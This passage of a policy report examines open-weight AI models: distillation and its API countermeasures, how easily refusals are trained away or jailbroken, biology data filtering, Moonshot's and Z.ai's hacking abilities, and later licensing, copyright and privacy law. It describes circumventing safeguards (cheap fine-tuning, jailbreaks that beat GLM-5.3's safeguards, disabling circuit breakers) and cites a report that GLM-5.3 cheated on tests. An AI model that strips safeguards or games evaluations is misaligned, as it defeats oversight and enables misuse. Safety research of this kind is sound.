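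Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, called the model "somewhat distilled" and put it about six months behind the closed frontier. He judged its post-training closer to the leaders than its pretraining. Learning from other models' answers would explain this pattern if Moonshot had done it, because those answers mostly help with post-training. Good reinforcement learning would also produce it.

Distillation probably saved the Chinese developers time on particular skills, especially when they were entering a new field. Lambert gives the example of a physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead, where a first set of answers from one of them would be a useful start. But a developer then has to generate and filter more examples and run its own reinforcement learning, in which most of the computation goes into generating text with the student model. No one has publicly demonstrated the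 agencies' stronger claim that distillation is the core of the rivals' progress.

### Defences and what they cost ordinary users

API providers try to recognise distillation from patterns across many requests, such as thousands of similar prompts from accounts that share a payment method. In February, Anthropic announced tools to detect these patterns, stricter identity checks, and an exchange of warning signs with other companies. The identity checks mainly affect students, security researchers and start-ups, because distillers had most often exploited the account programmes for those groups.

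Providers can also make their answers less useful for training. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June with safeguards that changed its answers to suspected distillers without telling them. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Makes Claude Fable Guardrails Visible After Apology* (2026) reports that researchers objected because hidden changes could spoil their evaluations. A scientist whose requests looked suspicious could have unknowingly published measurements of a deliberately weakened model. Anthropic apologised within days and called the hidden safeguards "the wrong tradeoff" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). It now openly sends flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

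A visible safeguard also has drawbacks. Distillers can probe it, and Anthropic had chosen the hidden version partly because that version could be aimed more narrowly and would interrupt fewer innocent customers. Three months later, the American agencies recommended that companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, which is close to what Anthropic had just given up.

A third defence protects the model's reasoning. Claude's API returns the reasoning encrypted, and customers send it back with their next request so the model can continue where it stopped. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now rejects a request if the customer has changed the earlier conversation, because distillers had used such changes to expose the reasoning. The rule covers all API accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, while on four other models it covers accounts opened since 31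 August 2026.

Honest developers also change earlier parts of a conversation, for example to shorten it or to give an agent a new tool. They now have to rewrite the software that does this or let the API drop the reasoning. Without the reasoning, the model may use many more tokens. People who use Anthropic's own apps do not have to do anything.

None of this can stop distillation altogether while companies sell access to their best models. Banned customers open new accounts, and they can still use the answers they have already collected. Colville notes that people openly advertise datasets of supposed Fable 5 answers on Hugging Face for use in distillation. Interconnects expects that a company set on preventing copying would have to withdraw its API and offer the model only inside its own products. It predicts that no leading developer will do so soon.

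### What private weights still protect

A competitor with API access can buy examples of a model's good work, but it still needs a capable base model to train on them. Pretraining one the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro takes about $22 million of computation, plus the experiments behind it. The competitor could instead start from another developer's published weights. If the weights of the model it is copying were public, it could start from those, as Anysphere did with Kimi K2.5.

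Keeping the weights private best protects abilities that the provider refuses to sell. If the provider's filters block advanced hacking, a customer cannot collect many examples of it through the API, whereas a downloaded copy contains whatever abilities its developer failed to remove. Skills that customers use every day, such as programming, are much less protected, because an answer that is useful to a customer is usually also a useful training example.

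Keeping weights private therefore gives a developer a lead that it has to keep renewing. For most skills that benchmarks cover, that lead lasts at most the measured lag of three to eight months. Strong open models are also reducing the number of skills for which rivals need to train on a closed model's answers. A model that a company uses only internally is much safer from copying because outsiders cannot collect its answers.

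## Do technical safeguards survive once the weights are public?

Developers try to prevent misuse of a model in three ways. They put safeguards around it, such as filters on requests and answers, monitoring, and identity checks on customers. They train it to refuse harmful requests. They also leave dangerous material out of its training data so the model never learns it.

Filters, monitoring and account checks run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to a downloaded copy of the model. Training builds refusals into the weights, but further training can remove them. If the model never acquired certain knowledge, a downloader can't unlock it by removing a safeguard and has to supply it themselves.

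### Refusals

Trained refusals are cheap to remove. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) warns that open-weight safeguards "can be circumvented when self-hosted". O'Brien, Casper and colleagues report in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that even methods designed to resist tampering fail within several hundred steps of further training. That much training would cost a few dollars for a model of the size they studied.

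Safeguards can also fail when nobody has modified the weights. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests CAISI gave it, even when CAISI used publicly known jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved developing an exploit, which is a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. Such requests need not look malicious, because security engineers also write exploits to show that a flaw is serious. UK AISI and CAISI similarly found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on simulated networks.

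OpenAI and Anthropic rely partly on safeguards outside the model. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, both require organisations to register before using their models that are best at exploiting flaws. A developer that publishes its weights cannot control access this way.

### Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford, tested whether they could keep a model from learning about a dangerous subject. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on all the data, while for others the team first removed text related to biological weapons.

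The filter used keywords that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on relevant topics in biology. It flagged any document that contained at least two of them, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The strictest version of the filter discarded every flagged document. In a less strict version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored nearly half of them, which it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

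The team tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about harmless facts that are close to the dangerous ones. It did not test whether the models could help anyone make a weapon. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 25% for guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a harder test, in which they compared the probabilities the model gave to each answer without showing the model the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on this test. The team found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

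With open weights, the greater concern is that someone will try to teach the model the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training their filtered models further on the kind of biology text they had removed. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards the team had added after pretraining could resist.

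One of those other safeguards was circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activations when it processes dangerous text. Further training on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological weapons quickly disabled it. A company adapting a model for its own purposes could therefore remove this safeguard by accident. The same training did not restore any of the biology knowledge missing from the filtered models.

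An attack of 10,000 steps is small in absolute terms, taking about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or $68 at $2 per GPU-hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more. They expect good training text to be harder to get, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make and truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. Someone who could write that material would already know much of what the developer had kept from the model. But nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

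The team also tried teaching the models falsehoods by having Claude rewrite the biology documents with incorrect facts and mixing the results into the last stage of training. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The team suspects that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

### Putting the missing knowledge in the prompt

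A model can also use information it never learned if the user includes it in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each question once with the abstract and once without it. The unfiltered model did well when given the abstract, and so did the filtered models, which could still read about the facts that filtering had kept them from learning.

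This matters more now that many models are agents that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find the right document could read it without a model, so the model may add little. That is a fair reply for a single fact, but it is less convincing for a stronger model that could read hundreds of papers and work out how they fit together for someone without training in biology. The experiment did not test that case, because the team chose questions that were trivial for anyone who had the abstract.

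Circuit breaking helped here because it made the models worse at using the abstracts. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no combination withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the abstracts.

A company that keeps its weights private could use this weakness to its advantage by filtering the training data and then giving trusted researchers access to a database of the removed material. The model could then help a vaccine laboratory without making the same knowledge available to other users. If the weights are published, anyone can connect the model to such a database.

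Filtering seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. When other teams removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or to go along with a harmful request, whereas precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents. If so, a developer can remove most of those facts by removing the documents.

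The models in the study were small and could not act as agents or even hold a conversation properly. The results give good reason to use filtering as one layer of protection, but they provide little evidence about models that can work out things they have not read.

### Why hacking is harder to leave out

Moonshot tried a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Reuters, the company removed cybersecurity material from both the training text and the reinforcement learning environments. It hoped to reduce the model's ability to find and exploit flaws without making it worse at programming.

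Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts to measure their effect. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of the company's own test, in which models exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

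The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, K3. Without the cuts, its score would have been 57.2 points higher than K3's. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Percentages understate differences near the top of a scale, so we also compared the models using CAISI's scoring formula. By that measure, the cuts removed about 27% of the gain in ability, assuming that all the tasks were equally difficult. By either measure, most of the improvement came from training that Moonshot did not consider to be about cyberattacks.

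The likely reason is that hacking draws heavily on general programming ability. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how it behaves with unusual input, run experiments and recover from failed attempts. It needs the same skills to fix an ordinary bug. Moonshot AI trained K3.1 Pro with reinforcement learning in hundreds of subject areas, and coding is one of the main things the company's customers pay for. A developer can remove a malware textbook from the training data, but removing everything that teaches a model to debug would ruin the product.

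The experiment probably understates what filtering could do. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so the filtering could not affect what K3 had already learned in pretraining. The filter may also have missed relevant material. A model that never saw any of it, as in *Deep Ignorance*, might show a larger drop. Even so, a skill that a model can build from harmless parts is much harder to filter out than a set of facts about viruses.

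### GLM-5.3

Z.ai took the opposite approach with GLM-5.3, announced on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 was the strongest test so far of what happens when anyone can download advanced hacking ability.

Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with its own Claude Mythos Preview, which it had withheld from general release in April because of its hacking skills. GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Blanco (2026), *GLM-5.3*, an article on a web-hosting company's blog. The difference could easily be chance. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic's researchers (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), notes that the restricted release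 let selected defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. The defenders had a head start of about five months before Z.ai published a model with similar hacking abilities.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and favours restricted access for such models, but other testers also found a large improvement. Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI, in its own assessment published on 17 September, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The security company Irregular tests models on attack scenarios that require moving through a simulated network in several stages. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 completed none of these scenarios and that K3 was the first open-weight model to complete one. Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three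 of 13 and refused none.

Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. This comparison matters less for a published model, because anyone running their own copy of GLM-5.3 could have removed better refusals. Those refusals would still have slowed down people who use the model through a host.

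Some of the evidence points to a smaller danger. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful attempts that Irregular reviewed, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, which could help it spot what had changed but would not help it find a flaw that had always been there. Blanco also cites Lambert's observation that, by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3. This is evidence against an immediate wave of attacks, but weaker evidence against quieter uses, because victims often cannot tell which model, if any, an attacker used.

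### Help for defenders, and a two-week delay

People who fix software flaws also benefit from a model that can find them. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Of these, 1,097 were medium or high severity, and some were about 40 years old. The website traeai reports that Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code. A company with private code can instead run GLM-5.3 on its own machines, usually for less than a closed model would cost. Fasano and colleagues, who criticise the release, accept that defenders can benefit.

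Whether defenders or attackers gain more depends largely on time. An attacker needs to find one flaw that still works, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a fix and get everyone to install it. Z.ai tried to give defenders more time by holding back the weights for two weeks. Meanwhile, it tested and strengthened the safeguards and offered the most sensitive functions only to selected partners and verified users, according to the business news site KrASIA.

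Two weeks may be enough to report serious flaws to the software's maintainers, but many organisations take longer than that to install a fix. Z.ai's delay was also little longer than the 12 days Moonshot AI left between announcing Kimi K3.1 Pro and publishing its weights. Any refusals that Z.ai strengthened in those two weeks became removable on the day it published the weights. According to The Decoder, UK AISI has warned that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

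### Testing for the worst case before release

If outsiders can retrain a model, its behaviour on release day is a poor guide to the risk. The developer can instead test how dangerous it can make the model through further training. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025, as Wallace and colleagues at the company describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They trained gpt-oss-120b further in biology and in hacking, and let it browse the web for the biology tasks.

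Even then, the model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both subjects. The retrained gpt-oss was perhaps slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance what was already available. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The results of such a test depend on the testers' skill and the methods available at the time, and someone may find a better way to retrain gpt-oss years after its release. Few outside evaluations go as far. CAISI left GLM-5.2's refusals in place when it measured the model's abilities, so its results on misuse are a minimum.

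Comparing a new model with those already available also has a drawback, because the least cautious developer then decides how dangerous everyone else's models may be. Once Z.ai had published GLM-5.3, another developer could release a model with the same abilities and truthfully claim that it added nothing new. Moonshot used a similar standard for K3.1 Pro because it did not want to publish weights that would extend the limits of hacking ability. On Moonshot's own test, the released model scored below DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, while the version without the cuts would have scored above it.

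Moonshot's 81% is also for the model as released. A worst-case test would measure K3.1 Pro after someone had trained it on the kind of material Moonshot removed. The 90.5% for the version without the cuts roughly indicates what this training might recover, though a specialist who cared only about hacking might get further.

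## What do licences, copyright and privacy law say about published weights?

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up technical control of the model but can still set conditions in a licence. Other people may also have legal claims, including authors whose books the model memorized and people whose personal details were in the training text. A company that downloads the weights has to consider the licence and these possible claims, usually without knowing what the developer trained the model on.

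### What the licences allow

The simplest licences come from ordinary software. The MIT licence, which DeepSeek chose for R1, lets anyone use, change, sell and republish the files as long as every copy keeps the copyright notice and the licence text. Apache 2.0, which OpenAI chose for gpt-oss and Alibaba for Qwen 3, is nearly as permissive, but people who publish altered files must mark them as changed. It also gives users a licence to the contributors' relevant patents. Neither licence limits who may use a model or for what purpose.

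Custom licences add conditions, often aimed at large companies. Moonshot, for example, released Kimi K2 under the MIT licence with one extra condition. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display "Kimi K2".

Willison (2026) points out in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the Kimi K3 licence is stricter. A company that sells access to models as a service needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates together earn more than $20 million in any 12 months. It needs this agreement before making any commercial use of K3 or a model derived from it. The limit covers all their revenue, not just what they earn from K3. A hosting start-up with $1 million in sales would need an agreement if its parent company earned $30 million.

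Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope openness and revenue at once but new US ban risks* calls this threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. The condition does not affect a law firm that runs K3 for its own staff, since the firm does not sell access to models. Moonshot can therefore charge companies that compete with its API without charging most other users.

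Under Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, only companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out need Meta's permission to use it. But the licence's other conditions also affect small companies. Anyone who builds a product on the model must display "Built with Llama", and anyone who publishes a model derived from it must begin its name with "Llama". Users must also follow a policy that bans, among other things, weapons development and practising law or medicine without a licence.

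### Can a developer own a set of weights?

Copyright probably does not protect weights. It covers original expression by a human author, and the US Supreme Court ruled in 1991, in a case about an alphabetical telephone directory, that hard work alone is not enough. A training program calculated the 2.8 trillion numbers in Moonshot's Kimi K3, and nobody at the company chose any of them.

Copyright protects expression, not the method used to produce it. This makes it difficult for a developer to claim copyright in weights by arguing that they result from its staff's choices of architecture, data and training settings. Nobody can see those choices in a table of parameters the way a reader can see an editor's choices in an anthology.

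Weights may have more legal protection in some other countries. British law has protected certain computer-generated works since 1988. The European Union has a separate right for people who invest in building databases, but its Court of Justice held in 2004 that money spent on creating the data does not count. This is a problem for a developer who claims the right over weights, because the training program creates all the numbers in them.

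If copyright protects the weights, a developer can sue anyone who copies them without permission, including people who never saw the licence. If it does not, the licence can work only as a contract, which binds only people who agreed to it. Someone who clicks "accept" before downloading Llama from Meta probably has a contract with Meta, but someone who gets the same file from a stranger may not. After the first LLaMA leaked in 2023, Meta sent GitHub a copyright takedown notice about a tool for downloading it, but a notice does not prove that the copyright exists.

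In either case, the developer also owns the trademark in the model's name and the copyright in any code and documentation its staff wrote. Trade secret law protects private weights, but that protection ends once the developer publishes them.

Commercial relationships may matter more than any of these rights. Willison found seven companies offering K3 on the day Moonshot published the weights, which suggests that some of them had made agreements with Moonshot beforehand. A host that ignored the licence would risk losing early access to the next model.

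A small company choosing a model should also check the licences of the models it was built from. If someone fine-tunes Llama and republishes it under the MIT licence, Meta's conditions still apply, because whoever fine-tuned it had no power to waive them.

### Is the model itself a copy of a book?

The dispute is over whether a model that has memorized a copyrighted novel or song contains a copy of it in the legal sense. If it does, every download of the model makes another copy, even if nobody ever asks the model for the text. Otherwise, the main risk is that the model's output infringes, and a company that uses the model to sort invoices faces little of that risk.

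Two European courts reached different results a week apart in November 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI in Munich because ChatGPT reproduced German song lyrics. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that the court found the lyrics "reproducibly fixed" in the model's parameters and considered the details of how memorization works irrelevant. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* adds that the court noted the model gave the tokens of the lyrics very high probabilities, "often close to 100%".

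OpenAI relied on an exception in European law that allows people to copy works for text and data mining (analysing them by computer to find patterns). Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, explains that the court applied the exception to the preparation of training data but not to the training itself. The court reasoned that lyrics left in a finished model no longer serve any analysis.

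The court ordered OpenAI not to reproduce the lyrics or store them on infrastructure in Germany. The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the dispute as pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich. One critic, Wyczik, argues in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the ruling stretches the meaning of "reproduction" far beyond what legislators intended.

The London case concerned Stable Diffusion, an image model whose weights Stability AI had published. Getty Images dropped its claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, but it still claimed that Stability had imported an "infringing copy" into the country. The High Court accepted that an intangible file could be an infringing copy, but only if it contained a copy of a work, as Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its (secondary) copyright infringement claims* explains.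 The judge found that Stable Diffusion did not store any of Getty's pictures, and that copying them to train the model was not enough to make it an infringing copy.

The rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because GEMA had shown that the model could reproduce its lyrics, whereas the London judge had to start from the finding that the model stored none of the pictures. If a British court found that a model contained a memorized novel, the London judge's reasoning could make importing that model unlawful, perhaps even by downloading it.

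Getty is appealing, arguing that a model can be an infringing copy without containing a copy of anything. The judge gave permission to appeal because the point has "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (quoted in Tobitt, 2025, *Getty vs Stability AI copyright ruling UK*). Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026. If Getty wins, importing a model could be unlawful because of how its developer trained it, even if the model has memorized nothing.

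The EU's Court of Justice may not settle the matter soon. In its first case on generative AI, the Hungarian publisher Like Company is suing Google over news articles. Advocate General Szpunar advised the court on 3 November not to answer the two questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the articles (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). He still gave a provisional view that training involves copying but does not conflict with the normal exploitation of the works or unreasonably harm their owners. That favours a broader reading of the text-mining exception than the Munich court's. The Court of Justice often follows such opinions but does not have to.

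### When the output is only probable

American courts have not yet decided whether weights can be a copy of the works a model was trained on. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) try to predict how the courts will rule. Cooper led the study that extracted *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, has represented Meta, Stability AI and Anthropic in copyright cases.

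US law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is "fixed", in a form stable enough for people to perceive or reproduce it. They need not be able to perceive the work directly. A compressed music file is a copy of a song because a computer can turn it back into the song every time. Microsoft Word does not contain the novels it can produce, because the user would have to type in the whole text.

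Lemley and Cooper place language models between these examples, depending on how much effort it takes to extract a particular work. Llama 3.1 70B reproduces the first *Harry Potter* book from a few opening words on every run, so they expect a court to find that the model contains a copy. They could not extract *Sandman Slim* from the same model, although Meta had trained it on that book, and they think the model contains no copy of it.

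The hard cases are works that a model reproduces only occasionally. If a prompt produces a passage once in a thousand attempts, the other 999 outputs come from the same weights. Lemley and Cooper argue that if the one match counts as stored in the model, the other outputs would seem to be stored there too, along with more possible texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. They conclude that such a passage probably comes into existence only when the model generates it.

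But the number of attempts depends on how the user runs the model. Suppose the model gives each of the 50 tokens in a passage a probability of 87%. Random sampling then produces the whole passage only about 0.1% of the time. Yet each correct token is also the most likely one, so a program that always picks the most likely token produces the passage every time. Lemley and Cooper accept that many passages with a probability of 0.1% are easy to extract this way. Whether the model contains a copy would then depend on the best practical extraction method, not on how often the passage appears in ordinary use.

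The main objection is that memorizing a text is not the same as copying it in the legal sense. Haviv and colleagues argue that weights are not arranged like a file and that the text appears only after someone supplies the right prompt. They compare extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, where a separate system has to turn the signals into an image. Lemley and Cooper reply that a model needs no separate system to write out a book. The prompt affects whether anyone sees the memorized text, but a prompt of a few words cannot have supplied the text of a 304-page novel.

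That seems right as an account of where the text comes from, but it leaves a problem for their test. They hold that memorized text is in the weights whether or not anyone can extract it, but that the law will probably recognise a copy only when extraction is easy. A model could therefore become an infringing copy because researchers invented a better extraction method, even though its parameters hadn't changed. Checking the model carefully before downloading it would not protect a company against this.

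Lemley and Cooper don't like the result either. They would prefer the law to focus on a model's outputs, but think this would require Congress to change the statute or courts to extend existing exceptions.

Under such a test, lawsuits would also depend on technical measurements that experts dispute. Cooper reports that prospective plaintiffs hoped to cite in court the study claiming that fine-tuned models reproduce up to 85–90% of some books, and have asked him about it. He published his criticism of the study partly for that reason.

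### What a finding of copying would mean for open models

If the weights contain copies, anyone who publishes the weights also distributes those copies. A closed developer may have many copies on its servers, but it does not distribute them. Lemley and Cooper therefore expect open developers to face more legal exposure for the same memorization, and see no good policy reason for the difference.

A model that has memorized only parts of a book may still infringe copyright, unless those parts are trivial or free to copy, such as a quotation from the Bible. A court could order the destruction of infringing copies. Removing one book from a model is difficult and can damage its other abilities.

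One of two likely defences to a copyright claim is that courts ignore trivial copying, and they might regard a passage that is very hard to extract as trivial. This defence suits closed models better than open-weight ones, because developers of closed models can make extraction harder with filters that users cannot switch off.

The other defence is fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts consider, among other things, whether the copying serves a new purpose and whether it harms the market for the original. A book stored in a model's weights does little harm to the publisher or the reader if nobody extracts it. But the model is often a commercial product, which counts against the defence.

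### Why the American training cases do not settle this

The best-known American rulings are about the copies a developer makes to train a model. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that this copying was fair use, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. The *Bartz* judge did not excuse Anthropic for keeping a library of pirated books, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle that part of the case. The *Kadrey* judge stressed that the authors had brought too little evidence of harm to their market, so authors with better evidence might win a later case.

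A Delaware court had rejected Ross Intelligence's fair-use defence that February. Ross had trained a legal research tool on summaries owned by Thomson Reuters, and the court ruled against it mainly because the tool competed with Thomson Reuters' own.

*Kadrey* concerned Llama, an open-weight model, but the court did not examine whether the weights contained copies of the books. In an earlier ruling in the case, the judge rejected as "nonsensical" a broader theory that the whole model was an adaptation of every book it had trained on.

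A company that downloads Llama copies the weights, but it did not make the copies of works used for training, so it does not need a defence for those. A ruling that training was fair use would not automatically cover copying weights that still contain a novel, although many of the same arguments would apply. A ruling that a developer trained unlawfully would not by itself make the finished model an infringing copy.

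### Personal data in the weights

Privacy law protects people whether or not they wrote the text that mentions them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people, so it applies to a model's weights only if they contain such information. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that they do not, because a model stores relationships between fragments of words rather than records about people.

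The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, took a different view in an opinion that December. It said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that regulators have to judge each model separately. To count as anonymous, a model has to meet two conditions:

- The likelihood that someone could extract training data about a person directly from the model is insignificant.
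- The likelihood that someone could obtain such data through ordinary use of the model, even by accident, is also insignificant.

The assessment has to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The list may be short for a model that only a company's employees can access, but for published weights it includes everything a stranger can do with a private copy, such as calculating exact probabilities or fine-tuning the model to undo its refusals.

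Suppose a model gives someone's real telephone number in one out of a million replies. A stranger who saw that reply could not tell the number from the wrong ones, but a stranger with the weights and a list of 1,000 possible numbers could calculate the probability the model assigns to each, and the real one might stand out. A model that looks anonymous through an API may therefore fail the test for anonymity once its developer publishes the weights.

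The board did not define "insignificant" as a number. Its opinion guides regulators but does not bind courts.

### Why erasure is hard after publication

The GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased. If a closed model reveals someone's address, the developer can block that output for all users within days and remove the address from the data for the next model. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version, but the copies people have already downloaded still contain the address.

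Under the GDPR, an organisation that has made personal data public and then has to erase it must take reasonable steps to tell others who are processing the data about the erasure request. A developer that publishes its model's weights rarely knows who those others are.

A corrected version of the weights may draw attention to what the developer removed, because comparing it with the old version can reveal the deleted text. If a person asks the developer to erase their address, the correction could make the address easier to find for anyone who has both versions.

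Regulators can order a developer to erase a dataset or a whole model. Such an order does not delete anyone else's copy, so a regulator would have to pursue other companies separately.

The board expects a company that uses a downloaded model to make an appropriate check of whether the developer obtained the training data lawfully, for example by finding out whether a court or regulator has ruled against the developer. A thorough check is rarely possible, because most developers of open models do not disclose their training data. If the model really is anonymous, the developer's past violations do not make using it unlawful. The company is still responsible for any personal data in its prompts and in the model's answers.

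### Who pays if a claim succeeds?

Several large API providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promise to defend business customers against certain copyright claims. Open licences usually offer nothing comparable. The Kimi K2 licence from Moonshot AI (2025) supplies the model "as is" and expressly gives no warranty that it does not infringe anyone's rights. The standard MIT and Apache licences give none either. Meta's Llama licence also requires users to cover Meta's losses if their use of the model leads to a third-party claim.

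In the United States, a company can infringe copyright without knowing it. If the owner registered the work in time, a court can award between $750 and $30,000 for it without proof of any loss, or as little as $200 if the company had no reason to suspect infringement. If a model contained copies of 1,000 books registered in time and no defence applied, the minimum would normally be $750,000.

A small company cannot realistically check a model for every book. Each experiment in the study of open-weight models cost roughly $6. At that rate, testing one model on the nearly 200,000 titles in Books3 would cost about $1.2 million, and Books3 is only a small part of what developers use for training.

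The risk of such a lawsuit looks low for now. Lemley and Cooper count more than one hundred American cases, but most challenge the training of models, which downloaders had no part in. The Munich order applies only to OpenAI, although another rights holder could use the same reasoning against a German company that stores a model with memorized lyrics.

A model's output is a more immediate concern, because a company that publishes a memorized passage makes a new copy that anyone can see. The company can reduce this risk by checking long outputs against existing texts before publishing them. Fine-tuning can make a model reproduce text that it previously did not produce, so the company should test again afterwards.

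A company that rents an open model from a commercial host does not store the weights itself, so the host would be the more obvious target for a claim about them. The company can also ask the host for the protection that closed developers offer. The host may refuse or charge extra, since it probably has no such protection from the model's developer.

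## Should governments restrict or encourage open-weight release?

A government can restrict open-weight releases, subsidise them, or leave the choice to developers. Each policy changes what a developer gains by publishing, so it helps to know why companies give away models that cost millions of dollars to make.

Some developers sell another product that a popular free model makes more valuable. Alibaba's cloud business sells access to its Qwen models and help with running them. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in 2024 that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models. Moonshot sells access to its own models, and the Kimi K3 licence lets it charge large hosts.

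Publishing the weights also attracts people who improve the model. They find its weaknesses, build applications on it, and publish datasets and fine-tuning methods that the developer can use in its next version.

Chinese developers have a political reason too, since their government wants open models. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee report that China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The government also has an industrial reason to want open models. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes what the Chinese government calls "general AI" as aimed at goals such as raising manufacturing productivity, with models tailored to particular industries. A factory can tailor a model more freely if it can download the weights.

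### Does openness pay for itself?

In *Competing for the Future of AI*, University of Florida economists Jamison and Yu (2026) tried to infer model developers' motives from their behaviour. They studied 95 models that Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI released between July 2023 and October 2025. They scored each model's openness from 0 to 1 by averaging six ratings, which covered its weights, licence, data, architecture, and how freely people could fine-tune and run it. They measured adoption by how many developers on Hugging Face built on each model.

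Their model includes an "exposure cost", because an open release helps rivals imitate the developer's work:

exposure cost = (κ / 2) × O²

Because openness is squared, each further step towards it costs more than the last. Jamison and Yu put κ at 105.41, so raising openness from 0.5 to 0.6 costs 5.8 units, and from 0.8 to 0.9 costs 9.0. These units have no dollar value. Nobody observed the leaked knowledge directly, and they chose κ to make the model's predictions match the openness that developers had chosen.

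In one study, the immediate benefits of openness covered less than half of its cost. The study's economic model accounts for the rest with future benefits, since more users lead to a better next language model, which attracts more users. Having a hundred more developers build on a language model was associated with a score about 0.05 higher for its successor, on a quality scale where the best model in the data scored 0.575. Alibaba was the only company with a statistically clear short-run benefit.

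Openness also did less for the adoption of better models. On a logarithmic scale, the estimated effect of openness on adoption was

6.45 − 14.92 × q

where q is the model's quality. At the median quality of 0.169 the effect was 3.9, and above about 0.43 it was negative. Jamison and Yu suggest that the best open models are too large for most people to run, so the freedom to download them matters less. A developer near the frontier also has more API sales to lose, which may explain why the leading companies keep their weights private.

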